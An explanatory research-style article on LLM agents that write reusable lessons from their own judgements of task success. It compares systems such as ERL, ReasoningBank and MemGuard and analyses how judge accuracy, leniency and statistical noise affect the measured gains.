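# Learning from self-assessment without environment reward: how accurate an agent's outcome judgements must be

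## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its own verdict?

In learning from self-assessment, a language-model agent improves by reviewing its finished tasks, without any outside report of whether they succeeded. The agent is a program built around a large language model. The model reads a request, writes out its reasoning, calls a tool such as a calendar or web browser, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it decides the task is done. The full record of one attempt, including all reasoning, actions and observations, is called a trajectory.

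Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dinner with colleagues to 20 October. The agent finds the dinner in the calendar, creates a new event on that date and reports that it has finished. But it doesn't delete the old event, so the calendar now shows the dinner twice. On a benchmark, a set of test tasks with known solutions, a checking program would compare the result with the correct one and return "failure" as the environment reward.

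Real calendars have no such program. For the agent to learn from the episode, a model has to read the trajectory and decide whether the agent moved the dinner. This decision is the verdict, and the model that makes it is the judge. The judge is often the same model that did the task. The verdict can differ from the true outcome, which is whether the agent accomplished the task according to the best available check.

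### The loop

The mistake with the duplicate event is a real one. Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, print the lesson that their agent wrote after making it. With that lesson as the example, the learning loop runs like this:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the system saves the trajectory.
2. A verdict arrives: success or failure.
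3. The model reflects. It rereads the trajectory together with the verdict and explains the outcome. Here the explanation was that the agent had created a new event and left the original in place.
4. The model turns the explanation into a guideline, a reusable lesson. Allard and colleagues ask for a trigger and an action. The trigger here is any instruction to reschedule or move an event. The action is to find the original, edit it if the tool allows that, otherwise create the new event and delete the old one, and then query the calendar to confirm.
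5. The system stores the guideline in a memory bank, usually with the task description and the verdict.
6. When a new task comes in, the system searches the bank for entries that look relevant.
7. It pastes them into the agent's instructions, and the next attempt begins.

In the printed example, the next attempt was at a different task, in which the user wanted certain wine-tasting events replaced with new ones. The agent cited the "safe reschedule" procedure in its reasoning and deleted each original event after creating its replacement.

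In this loop, the agent stores everything it learns as text that a person can open, edit or delete, and the model's weights stay fixed. That is a large part of the appeal, since many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that does not expose their weights.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as agent, judge and author of the lessons. The judge reads the user's request, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer. Its instructions include warnings, for example that an attempt probably failed if the user wanted the most-searched items in a shop and the agent never sorted by number of searches. The system then draws at most three lessons from each trajectory and adds them to its memory bank without pruning. For a new task, it retrieves by default the lessons from the single most similar past task, which it finds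 by comparing numerical representations of the task texts. Allard and colleagues instead have a second model score every stored lesson for relevance and pass on the top twenty.

### Where the verdict enters

A verdict is a single bit that a system can use in up to four places, and the harm from a wrong verdict depends on where the system uses it.

It can choose the reflection prompt. After a failure, the prompt that Allard and colleagues use tells the model to locate the step where things broke and write a rule against that class of error. After a success it tells the model to identify the "winning move" and write a rule that reinforces it. ReasoningBank has two separate prompts for the same purpose. Now put a wrong verdict into the dinner example. The judge reads that the calendar created an event, and calls the attempt a success. The model then has to explain a success that never happened,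 and the obvious explanation is that creating the new event was the right move. (The opposite error sends the model looking for a fault in a sound trajectory. It will probably find one.)

The verdict can also filter what the system stores. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes an agent that keeps its successful trajectories and reuses them as worked examples. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, simply accumulating successes raised the success rate from 73% to 89%. If a fallible judge does the filtering, the agent will store some failed attempts as examples and discard some successful ones.

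An agent can also use its verdicts to rank memories. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored score works as a reward once it affects which memories the agent reuses, even without training. In one design they analyse, the probability of retrieving memory *i* is proportional to e^(Q_i/T), where Q_i is the stored score and T sets how much the scores matter. At T = 0.5, a memory with score 1 is about seven times as likely to be retrieved as a memory with score 0, whatever the true outcomes were. Allard and colleagues use a looser version, in which the model that selects lessons is given a success or failure label beside each one, although the selection criteria in its prompt never mention the label.

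Finally, an agent can use a verdict to decide how far to trust a memory. The database-query agent that Asadolahi and colleagues built retrieves past cases by similarity alone, but it sees each case alongside the grade it once gave itself, so a wrong query with a good grade looks like a precedent.

Few systems use all four. ReasoningBank keeps lessons from both judged successes and judged failures, retrieves them by similarity, and shows the agent only each item's title and content, so the verdict affects the agent only through the reflection prompt. Results on how well one design tolerates wrong verdicts may therefore not apply to a design that also filters or ranks by verdict.

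### How to measure a judge

Take 100 attempts, of which 60 truly succeeded, and an invented judge:

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 54 | 6 (false failures) | 60 |
| Truly failed | 20 (false successes) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true outcome, which here is 54 plus 20 out of 100, or 74%. A false success is a failed attempt that the judge calls a success, and a false failure is a successful attempt that the judge calls a failure.

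The two kinds of error need separate rates. Leniency is the probability that the judge calls a failed attempt a success, here 20/40 = 0.50. Sensitivity is the probability that it calls a successful attempt a success, here 54/60 = 0.90. Asadolahi and colleagues write these as Pr[r = 1 | U = 0] and Pr[r = 1 | U = 1], where r is the verdict and U is the true outcome. Subtracting leniency from sensitivity gives discrimination, or J, which is 0.40 for this judge. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that calls every attempt a success. Such a judge's verdicts carry no information, yet it would be 60% accurate on these 100 attempts.

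Judges with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. Suppose a stricter judge approves 42 of the 60 real successes and 8 of the 40 failures. Its accuracy is also 74%, but its J is 0.50. If the system stores only the attempts a judge approves, the first judge yields 74 entries, of which 27% are wrong. The stricter judge yields 50 entries, of which 16% are wrong, but it rejects 18 good attempts instead of 6.

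Task difficulty also affects how many of the approved entries are wrong. Suppose the first judge, with the same leniency and sensitivity, assesses a harder batch in which only 30 of 100 attempts succeed. It now approves 27 real successes and 35 failures, so more than half of the approved entries are wrong. Its accuracy falls to 62%, while J stays at 0.40. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate and the direction of the errors.

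### Where the method came from

The early systems mostly did not face this problem, because they had outcome signals from the environment. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the next attempt at the same task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia articles, the environment checked each answer against the correct one and reported whether it was right. ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so the evaluator there was either a language model or a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. For programming, the agent wrote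 its own tests. Reflexion therefore already used some self-assessment, but to produce advice for retrying the same problem.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, carried lessons across tasks. Their agent retried each training task with Reflexion until it succeeded or ran out of tries. A model then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns across successes on different tasks, and maintained a list of insights. It could add, edit, upvote or downvote an insight, and the system deleted any whose count reached zero. On new tasks the agent had one attempt. Compared with the same kind of agent without the experience, success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues also fed the agent's reflections into the extraction of insights, and HotpotQA success dropped to 29%. They suspected that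 the reflections sometimes contained invented claims, which misled the extraction.

Fu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AutoGuide*, made the comparison more exact. They took two trajectories for the same task with different total rewards, found the step where they diverged, and had a model describe the situation at that step and write a guideline for that situation only. During a test, the agent sees the guidelines that fit its current state. On the Reddit tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, this raised the success rate from 8% to 47%. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) traces this line of work through Agent Workflow Memory (2024) and Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) to ReasoningBank.

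ExpeL and AutoGuide compare pairs of trajectories, which requires repeated attempts and an environment reward to show which trajectory was better. A deployed agent often has neither. Nobody has recorded the correct final state of a user's inbox, and retrying can be impossible or expensive, since a sent email can't be unsent and a second purchase costs money. Allard and colleagues therefore write guidelines from single attempts. Ouyang and colleagues also do without the reward, giving the agent tasks one after another without ever showing it the correct answers.

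### Can a model tell that it was wrong?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason to doubt that this could work. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Earlier papers, including Reflexion, had reported gains, which Huang and colleagues traced to the use of true labels. Those systems used the labels to stop once an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With labels, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning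 was correct.

Results with newer models are mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found sizeable gains on problems whose answers are easy to check. In one test, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but very easy to verify. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, and the model changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, the same model changed correct answers to wrong ones in 13% of cases, and its accuracy fell slightly overall.

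Other work is less encouraging. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five models the same chance to revise their answers. On multiple-choice mathematics, the people improved from 83% to 88% while the models barely changed, and on predicting film ratings from reviews, all five models got worse. Two GPT-5-series models showed the same pattern. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials-science benchmark, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of the worsened answers, the model had objected to a correct solution, which is a false failure in the terms above.

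Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, review their own work unprompted. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reviewing after the first candidate answer added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves; *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives SCoRe as an example. But some of the reported gains are suspect. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that most of the large apparent gains in the models it tested came from a second pass reformatting the answer so that the benchmark could read it.

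The claim that models cannot correct themselves now looks too strong. They do it fairly well where checking is much easier than solving, and unreliably elsewhere. It is less clear how far this applies to agents. Tao and colleagues attribute their result to a lack of external information, since rereading an answer adds nothing new about whether it is right. An agent's trajectory does contain external information, because it includes everything the tools returned. In another example from Allard and colleagues, the agent gave the email tool people's names instead of their addresses, and the tool returned an "Invalid email address" error that any judge could read. In the duplicate dinner example, the calendar accepted the new event without returning an error, and the old one becomes visible only if the agent looks at the calendar again before it stops.

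## What happened when an agent had to guess whether it had succeeded?

The agent in the dinner example learned that it had failed only because the benchmark's checking program reported it. Experiential Reflective Learning (ERL), the method of Allard and colleagues, normally relies on such reports. In one experiment they withheld the reports, so the agent had to judge from its own trajectory whether it had succeeded, then use that judgement to write its guideline. It was right about 70% of the time. The guidelines still seemed to help, but less than half as much as those written with the reports.

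### The tasks and the checker

ERL uses the *Gaia2* benchmark (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. The benchmark has ten "universes", each containing the full contents of one invented user's phone, with contacts, messages and appointments that are consistent with each other. ERL uses two categories of task, with 160 tasks in each. Execution tasks need a chain of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. Search tasks need a chain of lookups and a final answer, such as the city where most of the user's friends live.

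Allard and colleagues split these 320 tasks by universe into 244 source tasks and 76 test tasks. The agent, running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, attempted the source tasks and wrote guidelines from them. It then attempted each test task three times. The test tasks were set in different universes from the source tasks, so a guideline about a particular friend or appointment was useless and any gain had to come from lessons about tools and procedures.

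The checker determines the true outcome by comparing the agent's changes with a reference list of actions written by human annotators. It ignores lookups, requires exact matches for values such as event identifiers, and uses a language model to compare free text such as email bodies. Froger and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts.

The checker is stricter than many users would be. It can distinguish an agent that books an event at the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. It also fails an agent that sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference. Some verdicts counted as wrong below may therefore be about attempts a user would have accepted.

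### From an attempt to twenty guidelines

The reflection prompt describes the exercise as a post-mortem and gives the model the task, the outcome and the trajectory. It warns against vague lessons such as "I should be more careful with files" and includes a good example, which names the commands to run before opening a file whose location is unknown. The model must write a short analysis before the guideline.

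The "safe reschedule" guideline shows why the trigger-and-action form is useful. The wine-tasting task did not strictly match its trigger, since the user wanted to delete next month's tastings that had an attendee over 45, and put new events in the same slots. The agent applied the guideline anyway, to four tastings in a row. A stored copy of the original dinner attempt would have contained the mistake but not the rule against it. (Allard and colleagues did compare the two kinds of memory. On Search tasks, with 40 past attempts in the prompt, guidelines beat raw trajectories by 23.8 percentage points.)

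The larger GPT-5.2 selects the guidelines and is prompted to favour similar tasks, varied experiences and detailed advice. The twenty it passes on add about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) to instructions of about 12,000 tokens, and they remain in the agent's context at every step. The agent's success rate was 49.4% with one guideline per task and 56.1% with twenty. It was 53.3% when the twenty were chosen by numerical similarity of the task texts instead.

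### The result with guessed outcomes

The agent succeeded on 48.3% of the test tasks without a memory bank, 56.1% with guidelines written from true outcomes, and 51.2% with guidelines written from its own judgements of whether it had succeeded. Using its own judgements therefore improved on the baseline by 2.9 points, about 37% of the 7.8-point gain from using true outcomes.

The agent's judgements were 70% accurate, so it misjudged roughly 73 of the 244 source attempts. Each misjudged attempt produced a guideline explaining an outcome that did not occur. If retrieval neither favours nor avoids these guidelines, they make up about six of the twenty the agent is given on any test task.

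The agent's judgements of its own trajectories were 70% accurate, about 18 points better than answering "failure" every time. The agent succeeded on 42.0% of the Execution source tasks and 53.8% of the Search source tasks. These rates fit 47 successes out of 112 and 71 out of 132, or 118 successes and 126 failures in all. Always answering "failure" would therefore have been right 126 times out of 244, or about 52% of the time.

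Because successes and failures are nearly balanced here, the accuracy figure confines discrimination, J, to a narrow range. If all 73 errors were false successes, sensitivity would be 1, leniency 73/126 = 0.58, and J 0.42. If all 73 were false failures, sensitivity would be 45/118 = 0.38, leniency 0, and J 0.38. Any mixture falls in between, so J was about 0.4. If the gain were simply proportional to J, about 40% of it would survive. The measured 37% is close to that, but for reasons explained below, the match is weak evidence of proportionality.

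The two extremes produce very different memory banks, though. With only false successes, the agent would have written 191 guidelines as if explaining a success and 53 as if explaining a failure. With only false failures, the numbers would be 45 and 199. Allard and colleagues report a single accuracy figure without separating the two kinds of error, so readers can't tell which bank the agent had.

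As a comparison for their checker, Froger and colleagues gave a language model all the agent's actions and the checking criteria, and asked it for a verdict. It agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, close to ERL's figure. It recognised 83% of the real successes, but only 53% of the attempts it approved had succeeded. These figures imply a leniency of about 0.33 and roughly four false successes for every false failure. This was a different model with information that ERL's agent lacked, so a similar tilt towards false successes in ERL is plausible but unproven.

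### How much weight 2.9 points can bear

The overall score is the unweighted average of the Execution and Search scores. The published percentages are consistent with 48 Execution tasks and 28 Search tasks, or 144 and 84 attempts over three runs. One more Search success therefore raises the overall score by 0.6 points, and one more Execution success raises it by 0.35. At that rate, the whole gain from self-assessed guidelines is a net five to eight extra successes in 228 attempts.

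Luck alone could produce that. If every attempt is treated as an independent draw with success probability p₁ on Execution and p₂ on Search, the standard error of the overall score (the typical distance between a measured score and its long-run average) is

½ · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/144 + p₂(1 − p₂)/84 )

With the baseline's rates of 43.1% and 53.6%, the standard error of one score is 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 4.8 points. The 95% interval around the 2.9-point gain therefore runs from roughly −6.5 to +12.3 points. Even the interval around the 7.8-point gain from true outcomes just includes zero.

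The 37% is even less certain, because it divides one noisy difference by another. If the self-assessed score had been one standard error lower, at 47.8%, nothing would have survived, and if it had been one standard error higher, at 54.6%, the surviving share would have been 81%.

| How Allard and colleagues built the memory bank | Overall success | Gain over baseline | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
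| No memory bank (baseline) | 48.3% | | |
| All source attempts, self-assessed outcomes | 51.2% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| All source attempts, true outcomes | 56.1% | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Successes only, true outcomes | 49.9% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Failures only, true outcomes | 58.9% | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Iterative, true outcomes | 50.7% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Iterative, failures only, true outcomes | 54.3% | 6.0 | 1.3 |

The independence assumption is a simplification that overstates one source of variation in the scores and leaves out another. Every condition uses the same 76 tasks, and the agent nearly always succeeds on some and nearly always fails on others, so repeated scores vary less than the formula implies. But a second bank built by the same procedure would contain different guidelines, and running one bank three times doesn't average out that variation.

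Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured the noise from building and the noise from testing separately. They ran memory-building and prompt-improving methods many times, for a total of 1,030 complete builds, and tested each result repeatedly. Their results on ALFWorld's household tasks are a usable comparison because that test set has 67 tasks. With a small model and no memory, repeated scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with the 6.1 given by the independence formula. With ReasoningBank added, the standard deviation was 3.0 points when the same bank was retested, and the true quality of the banks had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across builds.

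Those numbers give a standard error of about 4.2 points for the difference in ERL's design, which compares three runs of one bank with three runs of the baseline. If all banks were equally good, the standard error would be about 2.2. The noise in ERL's comparisons is therefore probably between 2 and 5 points, assuming ALFWorld is a fair guide, which it may not be. The gain from true outcomes is distinguishable from noise at the low end of that range and doubtful at the high end. The self-assessed gain isn't clearly distinguishable from noise at either end.

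ERL's retrieval sweep looks noisy too. Using numerical similarity, the agent scored 57.1% on Search tasks with one guideline, 44.1% with two and 57.1% with three. The second guideline is unlikely to have done so much damage and the third to have repaired it. The sweep also used the same test tasks as the main result, and the 56.1% for true outcomes is the highest score in it. If Allard and colleagues chose twenty guidelines after looking at those scores, the 56.1% is probably slightly too high, and the loss from self-assessment slightly overstated.

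Zeng and colleagues use a standard formula, 2 · (2.8/Δ)² times the variance of one score, for the number of repetitions needed to detect a true difference Δ four times out of five. With a standard error of 3.4 for each three-run score, detecting a 2.9-point gain takes about 22 repetitions of the whole three-run experiment per condition, and detecting a 7.8-point gain takes three. Benchmarks with less variable scores need fewer repetitions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points in its own experiments, where ten runs per agent were enough to detect improvements of 2 points.

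ERL's reporting is not unusually careless for work on self-improving agents. Zeng and colleagues counted 171 comparisons with a rival method in nine other papers on such agents. The median lead was 3.4 points, and none of the comparisons had an error bar.

The experiment also tested only one level of accuracy and had no condition with random verdicts. Even if the 2.9-point gain were reliable, it wouldn't show whether the agent improved because its verdicts were right 70% of the time or would have improved with almost any guidelines about the phone's tools. Other researchers have since simulated judges across a range of accuracies.

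### Failures taught more than successes

Two ablations in the table suggest where wrong verdicts might do harm. The agent reached 58.9% with guidelines from failed attempts alone, which is higher than with the full bank. With guidelines from successful attempts alone, it reached 49.9%, barely above the baseline. The amount of material doesn't explain this difference, because there were 126 failed attempts and 118 successful ones. The full bank also has about twice as many guidelines as the failures-only bank and did no better.

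A likely reason is that a failure contains a specific mistake to fix, such as the dinner left on its old date. After a success, the model has to pick the "winning move" from a dozen ordinary steps, and it may well pick one that the agent would have taken anyway.

If the difference is real, a false success does more harm than one would expect from the accuracy figure. It removes an attempt from the useful group, whereas a false failure adds a guideline. That guideline may be unnecessary but harmless, such as advice to check the calendar once more, or it may forbid something that works. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the 9.0-point gap between the two banks is 1.9 standard errors and these are two of several variants.

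The failures-only recipe is also harder to use without a checker, because a judge must decide which attempts failed, and a lenient one will miss many of them. With a leniency of 0.33, a third of the failures would never reach the memory bank. Most of the attempts that did reach it would be real failures. At a sensitivity of 0.83, the judge would send about 84 real failures and 20 successes misjudged as failures from ERL's source attempts.

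### Learning while working

In the main version of ERL, the agent attempts all the source tasks without help and gets the guidelines only afterwards. A deployed agent would more naturally read its guidelines as it goes. Allard and colleagues tested this with an iterative variant. The agent works through the source tasks in batches, retrieving guidelines from the bank before each attempt and adding new ones after each batch.

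The iterative agent did better on the source tasks, rising from 42.0% to 44.6% on Execution and from 53.8% to 59.9% on Search. But its final bank helped less on the test tasks, scoring 50.7% against 56.1%. Allard and colleagues suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer naive mistakes, so its guidelines don't cover the ones that new tasks will provoke. Its lessons may also make sense only to an agent that already has the earlier ones. Keeping only the lessons from failures raised the test score to 54.3%.

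All of these iterative scores come from learning with true outcomes. If we take them at face value, changing the order of learning lowered performance about as much as misjudging three attempts in ten. If an iterative agent judged its own outcomes, a wrong guideline could also affect the later attempts that the agent learns from. ERL's self-assessment result does not cover that case.

### Other benchmarks, and the price

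Allard and colleagues also tried ERL with true outcomes on τ²-bench, where the agent plays a customer-service representative talking to a simulated customer, and found only a small gain. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Allard, tested the gain from true outcomes more thoroughly in *Daedalus*. They reran ERL with newer models, averaged five test runs per benchmark and reported standard errors. On AppWorld, another simulation of everyday apps, success rose from 44.3% to 58.6%, with standard errors of little more than a point on each figure. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench it rose from 57.5% to 64.0%, and on business workflows in AutomationBench from 31.7% to 33.4%. Chance could account for the last two differences. The AppWorld gain is far too large for that, although the standard errors come from repeated tests of one memory bank and don't show how much results would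 vary if the bank were rebuilt.

ERL's way of learning from true outcomes therefore works in at least some environments. Edy and colleagues gave ERL the environment reward throughout and did not rerun the self-assessed version, so the 51.2% has not been replicated. They also tested ACE, which keeps one growing playbook of advice. In this test, a model added to the playbook after every trajectory without receiving any verdict on whether the agent had succeeded. ACE scored 60.5% on AppWorld, slightly above ERL with true outcomes, but 26.3% on AutomationBench, below the agent with no memory. ACE and ERL differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the value of a verdict, but the AppWorld result shows that explicit verdicts are not always necessary for a large gain.

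ERL also adds expense. On Gaia2, using guidelines raised the cost of one full evaluation by 40%, from $15.27 to $21.40. Of the extra $6.13, writing the guidelines took $2.42, retrieving them took $1.38, and longer prompts accounted for the rest. The total excludes the 244 source attempts, which in deployment would be work that users wanted done anyway. The increase was much larger in the AppWorld rerun by Edy and colleagues, where the cost of a test run rose from $3.20 to $23.00. An operator without a checker still pays to write, retrieve and reread the guidelines, but on ERL's numbers gets a little over a third of the benefit.

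A newer experiment in a very different setting found a smaller loss. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot-control agent running on GPT-6 Astra that rewrites its notes after every attempt. The agent went through eight sequences of 20 scenes twice, starting with empty notes each time. In one run it was given the official success result and score after every attempt, and in the other it was not. On four high-precision tasks, such as inserting a peg, it succeeded 52.5% of the time in both conditions. In a comparison over the last five scenes of a sequence, the mean score was 71.2 with only the fixed task instructions, 90.0 with notes written without outcomes and 98.0 with notes written with them, so the notes written without outcomes produced about 70% of the gain. The agent used more tokens without outcomes, 3.29 million per attempt against 2.67 million.

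## How much do gains shrink as verdicts get less accurate?

The Gaia2 experiment compared only two judge accuracies, 70% and 100%. Testing the values in between requires setting the judge's accuracy deliberately, as Ouyang and colleagues did with ReasoningBank.

ReasoningBank uses two reflection prompts. The first, for attempts judged successful, is about why the attempt worked and which strategy would transfer to other tasks. The second, for attempts judged to have failed, is about what went wrong and how to prevent it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. At every step, the agent must also discuss whether to use each lesson it has retrieved, which gives it an explicit chance to reject a bad one.

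In one example, a user asks for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest order. With memory, it followed an earlier hint to go through the full order history and found the right date.

### The gains with an ordinary judge

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on 684 WebArena tasks and on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The agent fixes each bug by writing a patch, which must pass the project's tests. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by its standard error, assuming the tasks are independent.

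| Benchmark and model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 3.4 | 1.1 |

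Two of the five gains are larger than the noise by this estimate, and all five are in the same direction. The agent also needed fewer steps in every row, for example 8.3 instead of 9.7 on WebArena with Flash. With its own model as the judge, the agent got better results than the self-assessed version of ERL. Judging used only about 4% of the tokens spent per task.

An ablation of ReasoningBank on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks gives preliminary evidence of what the verdicts contribute. Flash solved 39.0% of the tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from judged successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from judged failures as well, so successes supplied about 70% of the gain. In ERL, which used true outcomes, lessons from successes added almost nothing, and the gain came from lessons from failures. The two results may disagree less than they appear to, because the 3.2 points that failures added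 in ReasoningBank amount to only six tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues also added failed attempts to two older systems that normally learn only from successes. Synapse, which reuses past trajectories as examples, rose from 40.6% to 41.7%. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts routines from successful attempts, fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. If the failures were not marked as failures, a judge that approved every attempt would have produced the same memory bank. Agent Workflow Memory would then have kept 3.2 points of its 5.4-point gain without useful verdicts, though the drop is again only four tasks.

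### Setting the accuracy by hand

For the accuracy experiment, Ouyang and colleagues again used the shopping tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first compared the real judge's verdicts with the benchmark's true outcomes, and 136 of 187 (72.7%) matched.

Ouyang and colleagues then replaced the judge with a simulated one. At 90% accuracy, the system received the true outcome with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1. It used this verdict to choose the reflection prompt, wrote its lessons and went on to the next task. They repeated this at 100% and at lower accuracies down to 50%.

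Success rates were similar when verdicts were 70% to 90% accurate and highest when they were 100% accurate. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that ReasoningBank is robust to noise in the verdicts. Two of them, Jun Yan and Chen-Yu Lee, wrote in an April 2026 summary that self-judgement "does not need to be perfectly accurate".

The flat stretch is more surprising than the accuracy figures suggest. When flips hit successes and failures equally often, a judge with accuracy *a* has sensitivity *a* and leniency 1 − *a*, so

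J = *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

Lowering accuracy from 90% to 70% therefore cuts J from 0.8 to 0.4. If the gain from memory depended on how informative the verdicts were, it should have shrunk a lot over that range.

The experiment may have been too small to detect such a loss. With 187 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/187), or 3.7 points, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is 5.2 points. If true outcomes raised the gain to 13 points, a little above the 10.7 that the agent achieved with its real judge, and the gain were exactly proportional to J, the score at 70% accuracy would be 5.2 points below the score at 90%. That difference is one standard error, so a single comparison might not clearly show the loss of half the gain at 90%. (Zeng and colleagues' measurements on ALFWorld suggest that the real noise may be about a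 quarter smaller, which makes little difference here.) The finding that 100% was best is subject to the same noise.

The most informative setting is 50% accuracy, where the verdict is a coin toss (J = 0) and any gain comes from having lessons at all. If the agent still gained ten points there, the judge would hardly matter. If it gained nothing, the verdicts would start to matter a great deal somewhere between 50% and 70%. Ouyang and colleagues describe this setting as a random-guess baseline, but their discussion of the results covers only 70% to 90% and 100%. They limit their claim to what they call a "reasonable" range, so the lower settings may have done worse.

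The evidence for robustness comes from one model on one website, and the noise is large enough to hide a substantial drop in gains as verdicts get less accurate. It does rule out a collapse at 70% accuracy, but the results with the real judge had already ruled that out.

### A steadier test

A newer paper, *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), repeated the experiment with four benchmarks and two models. It compared two systems that use a judge to control what enters the memory bank. The simpler system, a plain filter, uses the verdict once, to decide whether to store a memory.

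The other system, MemGuard, has its judge score each trajectory on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports this, whether its actions were valid, and whether the lesson would generalise. It rereads borderline trajectories with prompts that focus on evidence and on risk. A memory becomes active only if its score and the judge's confidence are both high enough. MemGuard puts lessons from failures in a separate pool and presents them to the agent as warnings. It also stores each memory's scores and later uses them to rank memories and settle conflicts between them.

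Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the judge's real labels before anything entered the bank. The gains below are the scores they report minus those of the same agents without memory, averaged over both models (Qwen-3.5-Flash and Qwen-3.5-Plus) and all four benchmarks: WebArena, SWE-Bench-Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), and Mind2Web (web tasks, scored by the share of correct steps).

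| Labels corrupted | J, relative to the uncorrupted judge | Plain filter: gain | Share of gain kept | MemGuard: gain | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 6.1 | 100% | 8.7 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 4.7 | 77% | 7.7 | 89% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.7 | 45% | 6.3 | 72% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 16% | 5.1 | 58% |

The second column assumes that corrupting a label means swapping success and failure. If this happens with probability ε, a judge's sensitivity *s* becomes *s*(1 − 2ε) + ε. Its leniency changes in the same way. J is sensitivity minus leniency, so the added ε cancels and J is multiplied by 1 − 2ε.

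Every increase in corruption lowered the score in both systems, with both models and on all four benchmarks. The plain filter's gain shrank roughly in proportion to J at first and then faster. With Qwen-3.5-Plus and 30% corruption, the filter scored 0.6 to 1.3 points below the agent without memory on three benchmarks and kept about half of its gain on the fourth, Mind2Web. On WebArena it also needed more steps than the agent without memory (10.9 against 9.8).

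These averages are much more precise than the results of the ReasoningBank sweep. In the uncorrupted conditions, the standard deviation across five runs was between 0.6 and 1.6 points for the filter and the agent without memory, so the standard error of a five-run average is below 0.8 points. The filter's drop from 52.0% to 43.5% on WebArena with Qwen-3.5-Plus is many times larger than this error. Where the filter scored slightly below the agent without memory, the difference could still be due to chance.

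Even the verdicts in the 0% row contain errors. Wang and colleagues checked 800 verdicts by hand and agreed with 86% of those from Qwen-3.5-Plus and 83% of those from Qwen-3.5-Flash. Swapping 30% of such labels lowers their accuracy to about 64%, and swapping 20% lowers it to about 70 to 72%. At roughly the accuracy of ERL's self-assessments, the filter therefore kept a little under half of the gain it had with the judge's original labels. That would probably be an even smaller share of the gain from fully accurate labels.

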